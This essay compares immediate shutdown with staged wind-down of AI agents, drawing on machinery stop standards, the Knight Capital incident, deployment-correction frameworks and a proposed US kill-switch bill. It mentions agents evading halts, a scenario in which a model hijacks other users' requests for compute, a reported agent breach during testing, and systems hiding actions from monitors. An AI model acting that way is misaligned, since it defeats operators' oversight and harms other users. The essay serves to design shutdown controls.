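# Immediate shutdown or staged wind-down: choosing how to reduce an AI system's autonomy

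## What can be stopped, and what counts as a safe state

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. Its autonomy is the range of things it can do without a person stepping in. When an agent begins to look unsafe, the people who run it have to narrow that range. One option is an immediate stop, which ends all of the agent's actions at once, without letting it finish its work. Another is a staged wind-down, which removes its permissions in a planned order over a limited time and ends in either a stop or a restricted mode of working. Engineers who build factories, railways and power plants faced the same choice long before AI agents existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

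### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. If asked to reorder a drug, it can write a request naming a supplier, product and quantity, but no order goes out until another program reads the request and acts on it. Developers often call that program the harness. It decides which requests to carry out, based on rules it is given, and connects the model to its tools and credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let an agent use an account or service). A permission is a kind of action the harness lets the agent take, and revocation means making a permission or credential stop working.

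Operators who want to reduce an agent's autonomy can therefore usually change what the harness permits and leave the model, including any faults, as it is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance scheme built on this distinction for the oil company ExxonMobil. The scheme grades what an agent can technically do separately from what the organisation allows it to do. The allowed level cannot exceed the agent's capability, but managers can raise or lower it within that limit without reassessing the agent's abilities. ExxonMobil has deliberately kept one of its data-engineering agents below the level its abilities would support.

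Commercial products already work this way. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes several modes the user can pick. Planning mode runs only read-only tools. Another mode approves file edits automatically, a third has a separate classifier model approve or deny each action, and the most permissive runs everything without asking. Users can also write rules for particular tools. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a tool blocks it in every mode, including the most permissive.

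A change in the harness affects only what the harness does next. It does not cancel an order that a supplier has already received, and it may not stop an action in flight, meaning one that a person or system has already approved, queued or delegated but that has not yet happened. A credential remains usable until the service that accepts it starts rejecting it.

### A ladder of autonomy

People have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels the car industry uses for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

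Scales like these mostly help designers decide how much autonomy to grant. Operators who are reducing autonomy need more steps near the bottom, so a six-step scale suits them better. In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a purchasing agent that can read stock levels, draft orders, place orders with approved suppliers, and add and pay new suppliers. The pharmacy depends on it for overnight restocking because the purchasing staff go home in the evening.

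| Rung | What the harness permits | The purchasing agent on this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | Any action its tools and credentials allow | Orders from anyone, and adds and pays new suppliers |
| Acts within limits | Actions inside fixed bounds, without asking | Orders from approved suppliers up to a spending cap |
| Acts after approval | Each action, once a person has agreed to it | Places an order after someone on duty confirms it |
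| Drafts only | Preparing actions that a person then carries out | Writes the order; a pharmacist places it |
| Reads only | Looking and reporting | Lists the drugs that are running low |
| Off | Nothing | Does nothing |

On the middle two rungs, a person decides whether to place an order, but the agent's access differs. An agent that acts after approval holds a credential for the ordering system, so only the approval check prevents a bad request from becoming a real order. An agent that only drafts doesn't need that credential, so the operators can revoke it.

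The approval check also depends on how carefully people review each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The gap doesn't prove carelessness, since most single requests may well be harmless. Still, 62% of users had either run the agent with its permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A pharmacist who has to approve forty orders during a night shift would probably be no more careful than these programmers at their desks.

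Not every agent has all six rungs. At the observer level, the highest on the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose, the agent plans and executes everything itself. The user can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off switch. Operators can't wind such an agent down in stages, because it has no stages between running and off. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list what happens after someone uses the switch as one of the open questions for designers at that level.

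### Safe, and safe for whom

Stopping an AI system can leave it in a dangerous condition. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". But Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that legal provisions like this rarely give enough detail to settle what a safe state is.

Car engineers have a more careful definition. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that their field used words like "fail-safe" in overlapping and sometimes contradictory ways, and proposed a consistent set of terms. They define a safe state as one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so the definition depends on people having agreed how much risk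 is acceptable. For an agent that may sit unattended until morning, it makes sense to also require that the system can remain in that state without further action. A car parked in a lay-by with the handbrake on meets both conditions, but a car stalled in the middle lane of a motorway meets neither, even though it has also stopped.

The taxonomy then sorts systems by how they respond to faults. For a given combination of faults *f*, the system gets a value *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer doing its job, and −1 otherwise.

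A system is fail-safe for *f* when *o(f)* = 0, meaning that it stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. Railway signals are the classic example. IEEE's overview *Fail-safe Systems* describes how nineteenth-century engineers designed them so that a broken wire or failed relay made the signal show "stop", never a false "proceed". It calls the general principle de-energize-to-safe, meaning that the unpowered state is the safe one.

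When *o(f)* = 1, the system keeps operating, and Stolte and colleagues compare its available performance, *p_a(f)*, with its nominal performance, *p_nom*, which is the performance expected without a fault. If *p_a(f)* < *p_nom*, the system is fail-degraded. For example, a car in "limp home" mode still runs with an engine fault, but more slowly. Planned operation of this kind after a fault is called a degraded mode. If *p_a(f)* ≥ *p_nom*, the system is fail-operational, like a battery-backed power supply that keeps a computer running through a short power cut. When *o(f)* = −1, the system is fail-unsafe because it cannot hold a safe state.

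These labels apply to a system only with respect to particular faults. The purchasing agent could be fail-safe if its server crashes, because ordering stops and staff can see that it has, but fail-unsafe if a forged invoice leads it to pay a fraudster.

Whether a stopped part is safe also depends on the parts around it. Stolte and colleagues describe a car in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the steering together. When A develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack. Taken by itself, motor A has failed safely. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if B can supply all the torque that the car's design calls for, and fail-degraded if B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely. If B can't supply even that, nobody can steer the car, even though motor A has stopped safely. Likewise, the purchasing agent can't pay anyone once it is off, but whether the hospital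 is then safe depends on how long the drugs on the shelf will last and whether anybody else can order more before they run out.

The car definitions need some adapting before they fit an agent. The vehicle standard behind them counts only injury to people as harm, while a hospital also cares about losing money. The definitions also assume distinct faults that engineers can list in advance, and Stolte and colleagues question whether that is practicable in real complex systems. An agent's operators often have no identified fault, only behaviour that looks wrong. They have to find a state that would be acceptable under each of several possible explanations, which is harder than looking up the response to a known failure.

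### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders don't treat stopping as a single act. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, gives them three categories of stop to choose from, and its European edition, *EN 60204-1:2018*, sets them out as follows:

- Category 0 removes power at once from the actuators, the parts that make the machine move. This is an uncontrolled stop.
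- Category 1 is a controlled stop. Power stays available to bring the machine to rest, and goes off once it is at rest.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

In the Universal Robots manual *Stop Categories*, a category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the robot arm, wherever the arm is. In a category 2 stop, the arm keeps to its planned path as it slows down, then stands still with its drives powered.

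The standard allows an emergency stop to be either category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the particular machine. The stop has to end the hazardous motion "as quickly as practicable without creating other hazards". As an exception, power may stay on after an emergency stop where cutting it would add to the danger, provided that something checks that the machine stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

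The European Commission's 2024 guide to the EU's machinery rules explains why stopping everything at once can be unsafe, and its reasons apply well beyond machinery. Some machines need power to hold up parts that would otherwise fall. Cooling systems and dust extractors may have to keep running while everything around them stops. The rules don't require an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance where stopping faster than normal could make the machine unstable or break it apart. After someone presses an emergency stop button, releasing it must never restart the machine, only make a restart possible.

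The three categories apply fairly directly to the purchasing agent. In a category 0 stop, the operators revoke every credential and end the program mid-task, perhaps with half of the night's orders placed and no record of which ones. In a category 1 stop, the agent completes or cancels its current order and then loses its access, which is a very short staged wind-down. In a category 2 stop, the agent pauses but keeps its credentials. This lets it resume quickly, but an error in the pausing software could also restart it. The European Commission cites this risk as its reason for requiring a monitor on machines that stop with their power on.

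Cutting the power to a factory press stops the whole machine, and the press can't do anything to prevent it, but neither is reliably true of an AI agent. Perez treats agents as a separate kind of stopping problem, alongside escalators, process plants and railways, because stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere and because a capable system may work around attempts to halt it.

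### The purchasing agent at 2 a.m.

At 2 a.m. the hospital's on-call engineer gets an alert. In the past half hour the purchasing agent has added a supplier that nobody on duty recognises and drafted an order several times the usual size. A forged email may have misled the agent, or the model may be malfunctioning. The regular wholesaler may also have run out of a drug, in which case finding another source is part of the agent's job. The engineer can't tell which explanation is right, and the restocking is half done. The pharmacy may run short before the day staff arrive if she switches the agent off, but leaving it on may send the hospital's money to a thief. The amount lost would depend on how fast the agent can pay and how long she waits.

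There are three positions on what should happen next. The first is that she should revoke all the agent's access immediately, because nobody understands what it is doing and any further action could add to the damage. The second is that she should wind it down in stages, removing its access to payments and new suppliers straight away but letting it order from approved suppliers until the restocking is finished or a person has taken over the work. The third is to build a fallback in advance, which could be a simpler system, an earlier version of the agent or a human procedure. The fallback would take over the restocking, so she could cut the agent off at once and the pharmacy would still get its drugs.

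## The case for stopping at once

If the engineer cuts the purchasing agent off at once, she treats it as machine builders treat a dangerous machine. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action, such as hitting a red button, be enough to start the stop. The stop must always be available and must override everything else the machine is doing, except protective functions such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire. It then holds, and no start command works, until someone deliberately resets it.

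The standard also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to weigh its effects before pressing it. A machinist who sees a colleague's sleeve going into the rollers shouldn't have to wonder what a sudden halt will do to the motor. The stop must end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring anyone to do anything further. To achieve this, designers can choose in advance how sharply the machine slows down, or fix a shutdown sequence for it to run through.

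Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, often have automatic shutdowns, called trips, that start without human action when a measured value, such as the pressure in a vessel, crosses a set limit. Engineers commonly wire the trip circuit on the same de-energize-to-safe principle as railway signals, so that a power failure or a cut cable also shuts the plant down. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice, although IEC 61511, the main standard for such systems, doesn't require it.

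An AI developer could copy the arrangement by giving an agent credentials that expire every few minutes unless a monitoring program renews them. If the monitor crashed, the agent would lose its access. Stopping by default can also expose tampering. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Because the attackers targeted the system meant to stop the plant, the case also shows the risk of relying on software for shutdown.

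### Why one stop for everything

A single stop is easy to test. The hospital can switch the purchasing agent off on a quiet afternoon, try to place an order through it, and check that nothing goes out. A staged wind-down is harder to test because any one revocation might fail to take effect. An agent with *n* permissions could therefore end up with any of 2^*n* combinations of them, which is 16 for four permissions and 1,024 for ten. A careful team would test only the likely combinations, and a real emergency could produce one it hadn't tested.

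An immediate shutdown also lets the engineer act before she knows what has gone wrong. To remove only the dangerous permissions first, she would need to know which ones they are, and that depends on the fault. If the agent is acting on a forged email, blocking payments to new suppliers may be enough. If the model is malfunctioning, its orders to approved suppliers are suspect too. Switching everything off deals with both problems, and is a mistake only if the new supplier is genuine. OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its own agents. Its responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

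Stopping everything also limits the harm, even when nobody knows how bad the fault is. Suppose the agent can do at most *r_i* pounds' worth of damage per minute with permission *i*, and keeps that permission for *t_i* minutes after the trouble starts. The total damage is then at most the sum of *r_i* × *t_i* over all its permissions, plus any damage from actions already under way. The engineer can rarely estimate the *r_i* for an agent that is behaving strangely, but she does control the *t_i*, and an immediate stop makes all of them as short as she can manage. The sum leaves out harm caused by the stop itself, such as leaving a pharmacy without drugs, so it justifies an immediate stop only where that harm is small.

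Another argument applies only to an agent capable enough to work around attempts to halt it. Such an agent would learn from each stage of a wind-down that more restrictions were coming, and would still have some permissions to use in the meantime. A sudden stop gives no such notice, provided it reaches everything the agent is running.

Finally, people may choose partial measures because doing so is comfortable. If the engineer lowers the agent's spending cap, she has done something, nobody has to come in from home, and the pharmacist doesn't ring to complain. These reasons have little to do with how dangerous the agent is. Firms face the same temptation on a larger scale, and Perez points out that whoever profits from a system's continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. If the on-call instructions offer only shutdown, the engineer can't pick a milder option to avoid a fuss,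 but she can still do nothing, and she may be more likely to if her only option is drastic.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its programs cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

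The program, an order router called SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight had stopped using one SMARS feature, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once it had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved that counter to another part of the program, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.

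In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages over several days from 27 July, but one of them did not install it on the last of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and no one noticed the mistake.

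On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the market for customer orders it had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

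Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 until then, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Knight's main risk-monitoring screen relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they were coming from.

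Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so new orders arriving there now triggered it, and the router sent out even more orders. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One trading group at Knight already had some strategies that shut down automatically once they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

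The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. Had it built up evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. It probably didn't, since the attempted fix made matters worse, but disconnecting early would still have saved Knight a great deal. The case is good evidence that people shouldn't have to diagnose a fault while it is doing damage, since Knight's technicians guessed wrong even about their own code. It also supports the concern about untested combinations, because nobody had planned or tested running seven new servers alongside one old one.

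The Knight case is much weaker evidence against a planned wind-down. Removing the new code was an attempted repair and did not restrict what the router could do. Staff who had rehearsed blocking new orders first and investigating afterwards might have done just as well as staff who shut the router down immediately. An immediate shutdown would also have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought.

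### Limits and halts in the stock market

Knight had broken a rule already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010 for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

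The firm-wide capital limit is an automatic kill function: it cuts off orders even if no one yet understands the fault. Knight had no such limit connected to its router. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule still applies, and FINRA, which supervises American brokers, has a section on it in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

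Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds, based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls from the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% can trigger a temporary halt between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The halts are meant to interrupt a decline so severe that there may soon be too few buyers. They would be little use against a fault like Knight's, which can do enormous damage in 154 stocks without moving the index by 7%, especially when it is buying some and selling others.

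American exchanges limit price moves in individual stocks with a system of price bands called limit up-limit down. The SEC (2026) approved an amendment that phases in price bands for overnight trading. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes the exchanges' proposal. The bands sit 20% above and below two recent prices for each stock, with a minimum width for low-priced shares, and firms that run overnight trading must have policies to prevent trades outside them. Unlike daytime trading, the overnight session has no automatic pauses, but the exchange where a stock is listed can halt trading in it, and the halt lasts for the rest of the session.

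Supporters of immediate stops can fairly cite the capital limits and the market-wide halts. Regulators and exchanges set those thresholds in calm conditions, so nobody has to argue about them during a crash. The price bands are milder because they let trading continue within fixed bounds, like an agent that acts within limits, and overnight a person has to decide whether to go further. Regulators therefore don't require a full stop at every sign of trouble, even in a market where stopping is technically simple.

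### A stop that injures

An abrupt stop can hurt people, for example on an escalator. For ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a glide stop, which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency button stops them immediately, which Perez notes can injure riders. Anyone can press it. London's transport authority deters misuse with a fine for using emergency equipment without reasonable cause. Washington's authority at first did not publicise its buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall.

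Defenders of the immediate stop have a good answer to part of this, because ISO 13850 already forbids a stop that creates new hazards and lets the designer choose a gentler deceleration. If a stop throws people down the steps, its designer should improve it, and the rider at the bottom should still press the button without hesitating. Washington's experience also shows the danger of worrying too much about needless stops. The authority put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Nobody can know whether a sign would have saved that person, but a better chance of preventing such a death is worth a few bruises.

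The answer, however, depends on the designer having worked out the effects of a stop in advance. Like the EU's machinery rules, ISO 13850 exempts machines that an emergency stop would not make safer, and some equipment, such as a nuclear reactor, needs cooling long after it has stopped. The standard also does not treat the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. If the hospital has never worked out what happens to its overnight restocking when the purchasing agent is shut off, the engineer cannot press the button as confidently as a machinist could. She would have to consider the effects herself at 2 a.m., which the standard is meant to make unnecessary.

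### A stop that nobody uses

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past before someone called the emergency services about 18 minutes after the fall. Perez adds that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. No one pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall, and McCluskey died ten days later.

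Few emergency stops are easier to use than an escalator's. The passers-by could see the danger, and they would have lost nothing by pressing the button. They didn't need permission either. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes a statement in which the Boston transit authority stressed that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. An on-call engineer has far more reason to hesitate, because the danger she sees is ambiguous, stopping the system will disrupt the hospital, and she may have to explain herself in the morning if the new supplier turns out to be genuine.

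Even trained professionals often fail to stop when an explicit rule requires it. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around again if their approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. Perez cites a finding from a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Going around uses fuel and takes time, and pilots may expect the landing to work out.

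Defenders of the immediate stop reply that people can learn to use it. After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time someone pressed a button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed it, and that the rider suffered a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but two incidents can't establish that, and someone standing so close might have pressed the button anyway. The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are before they step on. The hospital could do the equivalent by letting every on-call engineer practise switching the agent off, and by promising in writing that nobody will be blamed for a false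 alarm.

Supporters of immediate shutdown can also point out that somebody still has to start a staged wind-down on the same doubtful evidence, and then make further decisions as it goes on. Someone who can't bring herself to order a shutdown may find those decisions just as hard. This is a fair point, but some steps would do much less harm than others if they were mistaken. An engineer who would hesitate for an hour before cutting off a pharmacy's supplies might block payments to an unknown supplier within a minute, because hardly anyone would suffer if she were wrong.

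The remaining reply is to shut the agent down automatically, as a refinery does with its equipment, instead of relying on people. The hospital could cut off all the agent's access whenever it tried to pay a supplier it had added that night. This would work at 2 a.m. without anyone needing the courage to stop the agent. But it would also shut the agent down every time the regular wholesaler ran out of a drug and the agent properly looked for another source, which is when the pharmacy needs it most.

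## The case for winding down in stages

The hospital could choose a milder automatic response. When the agent tried to pay a supplier it had added that night, the harness would freeze payments to new suppliers and leave everything else running. One purchase would arrive late if the supplier was genuine, but the rest of the restocking would carry on, and the hospital would keep its money if the supplier was a fraud. People who favour a staged wind-down would handle most alarms this way, starting with the step that does least harm if the alarm is false, then restricting the agent further until it has stopped or is working within tight limits.

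Supporters of a staged wind-down expect operators to act sooner when the first step would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. An engineer might block payments to an unknown payee on even a one-in-ten chance that a forged email has fooled the agent. How likely a problem must be to justify a step depends on the harm from acting needlessly and the harm from failing to act. If shutdown is the engineer's only option and she waits for better evidence, the agent keeps all its permissions in the meantime.

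Inaction seems to be the usual failure. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Milder options would not have helped in every one of these cases. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out, and a wind-down needs such means too.

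Stages also leave time to hand over work that depends on the agent. While the agent can still read stock levels, the night pharmacist can get a list of what it has ordered and what is outstanding. Process plants already work like this because the law requires them to have procedures for an orderly shutdown.

A wind-down can also preserve evidence, because ending a program mid-task may wipe the working memory that holds the messages it was acting on. The agent's behaviour under restriction is evidence too. If it keeps looking for ways to pay the same unknown account, a forged email becomes a more likely explanation than a shortage at the wholesaler. But operators can keep most of this evidence without letting the agent carry on. They can copy the logs and pause it, and TechTarget, a technology publisher, describes a "session quarantine" that suspends a faulty task or queue of transactions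 without crashing the agent. Operators need to leave the agent some freedom only if they want to see what it does next.

Finally, a staged wind-down is easier to reverse if the alarm was mistaken. If the new supplier proves genuine, the engineer restores one permission. After an abrupt stop, she would have to issue new credentials and check the half-finished orders by hand so that no drug was bought twice.

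### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) turned these ideas into a plan for AI developers in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They had found very little public work on what a company should do when a model that passed its tests turns out to be dangerous in use. They adapted their plan from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It applies only where the developer or a partner controls access to the model, because most of the restrictions can't be enforced once anyone can download it.

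The options fall into five groups:

- Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved customers and cuts off everyone else.
- Limits on frequency: it caps the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications.
- Restrictions on capabilities: it filters out dangerous outputs, reduces how much text the model can process at once, stops customers from retraining it, or prevents it from setting itself new sub-goals.
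- Restrictions on uses: it bans the model from high-stakes applications, takes away tools such as web browsing, or offers a narrower version built for one job.
- Shutdown: it withdraws the model from the market, cuts power to the servers, destroys the model, or bars its return until an independent review approves it.

Developers can combine restrictions, for instance by limiting the model's autonomy only in high-stakes uses. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. If the threshold for shutdown were low, the company would repeatedly take its model offline unnecessarily.

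O'Brien and colleagues accept that emergency shutdown is sometimes necessary, because it can interrupt a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. But a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications, and in some industries people could die as a result. The developer may also lose business to less careful rivals, so they suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to make companies willing to shut a model down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will take longer to withdraw models that customers have built into their own systems.

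In one of their invented scenarios, a user asks a newly released model to develop a universal antiviral. That copy determines it needs more computing power, breaks into the channel carrying other customers' requests, and replaces some of them with pieces of its own task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%.

When customers mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends the service for all but a small set of essential customers. Those customers keep getting wrong answers, and the security team notices that the wrong answers all concern biology. By 5 a.m. it has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and orders a full shutdown without them. The team later discovers that the model itself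 hacked the system. The company also holds back its earlier models until it can test them for the same behaviour.

The partial suspension in this story did not require a diagnosis, and the traffic that continued provided the clue. But it also let the model keep hijacking essential customers' requests until 5 a.m. The automatic limit may also have been slow to trigger. Only about one in ten stray answers reached a person who could complain, so if the limit counts complaints as a share of all responses, stray answers alone would not trigger it until they made up 30% of the total, at around 3 a.m. Exemptions are safe only if the exempted accounts are secure, so in another scenario, where attackers could break into approved customers' accounts, the company cuts off everyone immediately.

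Later frameworks for agents have kept the basic plan. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose graduated containment, using a financial trading agent as their running example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes their "containment ladder", which starts with limits on how often an agent can use its tools, moves on to isolating sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch with no recovery.

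### The AI Kill Switch Act

The same approach has reached the US Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Despite its title, the bill pairs a shutdown requirement with a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is O'Brien and colleagues' term. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring large AI companies to keep the technical ability to:

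- stop a system's inference, meaning its production of outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

In writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring a set of measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk:

- throttling the system, by slowing its outputs or by limiting its users or computing power
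- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The Secretary must consider, too, the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Lieu's descriptions of the bill go further than its text. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill would establish a graduated response framework, among other things. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) sums up the design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". But the bill would require the Secretary only to consider graduated measures, not to include them in the rules. Emergency orders would have to be proportionate to the incident, which favors restrictions over shutdown where they are enough, but the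 Secretary wouldn't have to try a restriction before ordering a shutdown.

The emergency power would also come too late for the early, less disruptive step that makes staging attractive. The graduated measures would apply once there was evidence of a credible risk, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include conduct that can occur before any harm, such as a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Before that determination, any restriction would depend on the rules or on the company's own judgment.

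After an order, the company would have to preserve the system's telemetry and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), notify users, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Lieu's main example of what goes wrong without such a law is the Commerce Department's use of an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. He complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. According to Perez, however, the order barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and restored access in stages by 1 July. A developer has to build the means of applying a partial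 restriction before anyone orders one. The bill's requirement to be able to suspend particular users would help, but not if the company had never recorded the characteristic that determines whom to suspend.

The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if their developer offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover the hospital, though it might cover the company behind the hospital's agent's model. Incidents during structured testing don't count, which could exclude the episode that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

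In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. Its prospects had looked poor in September, when senators from both parties said that no AI bill was advancing. That month Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on a planned Senate bill to require a shutdown mechanism.

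### Winding down the purchasing agent

The hospital therefore has to write its own plan. In the version below, the alert comes at 2 a.m. and the engineer starts the sequence with one command. The times are illustrative.

| Time | Step | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | Block new tasks and delegation | Keeps the job from growing or spreading to other agents | New requests from the wards wait for a person |
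| 2:05 | Remove irreversible actions | The hospital's money and records | A genuine new supplier waits until someone pays it by hand |
| 2:10 | Cap amounts | Limits the loss from orders that still go out | Large legitimate orders stall |
| 2:20 | Require approval | Lets a pharmacist catch a wrong drug or quantity | The pharmacist's time and attention |
| 3:30 | Allow reading only | Ends the agent's ordering but keeps its stock reports | Staff place every order themselves |
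| 4:00 | Stop | Ends the remaining risk from the agent | Staff lose the reports, and work that nobody has taken over stays undone |

The engineer blocks new tasks first, because otherwise the job would keep growing while she wound it down. She has to block delegation at the same time, because any work the purchasing agent handed to another agent with its own credentials would continue after the purchasing agent lost its access.

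To decide which actions to remove next, the hospital could use the method in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. Paying a supplier and deleting a record clearly belong on the list. An order to the regular wholesaler is harder to classify, because the hospital can cancel it only until the van is loaded.

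These removals come before the cap because a cap still lets individual mistakes through. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that rate limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do but can't prevent a single high-impact action. The cap should apply to the agent's total spending per hour rather than to each order, because an agent could get round a per-order cap by splitting a refused order into smaller ones, even without intending to cheat.

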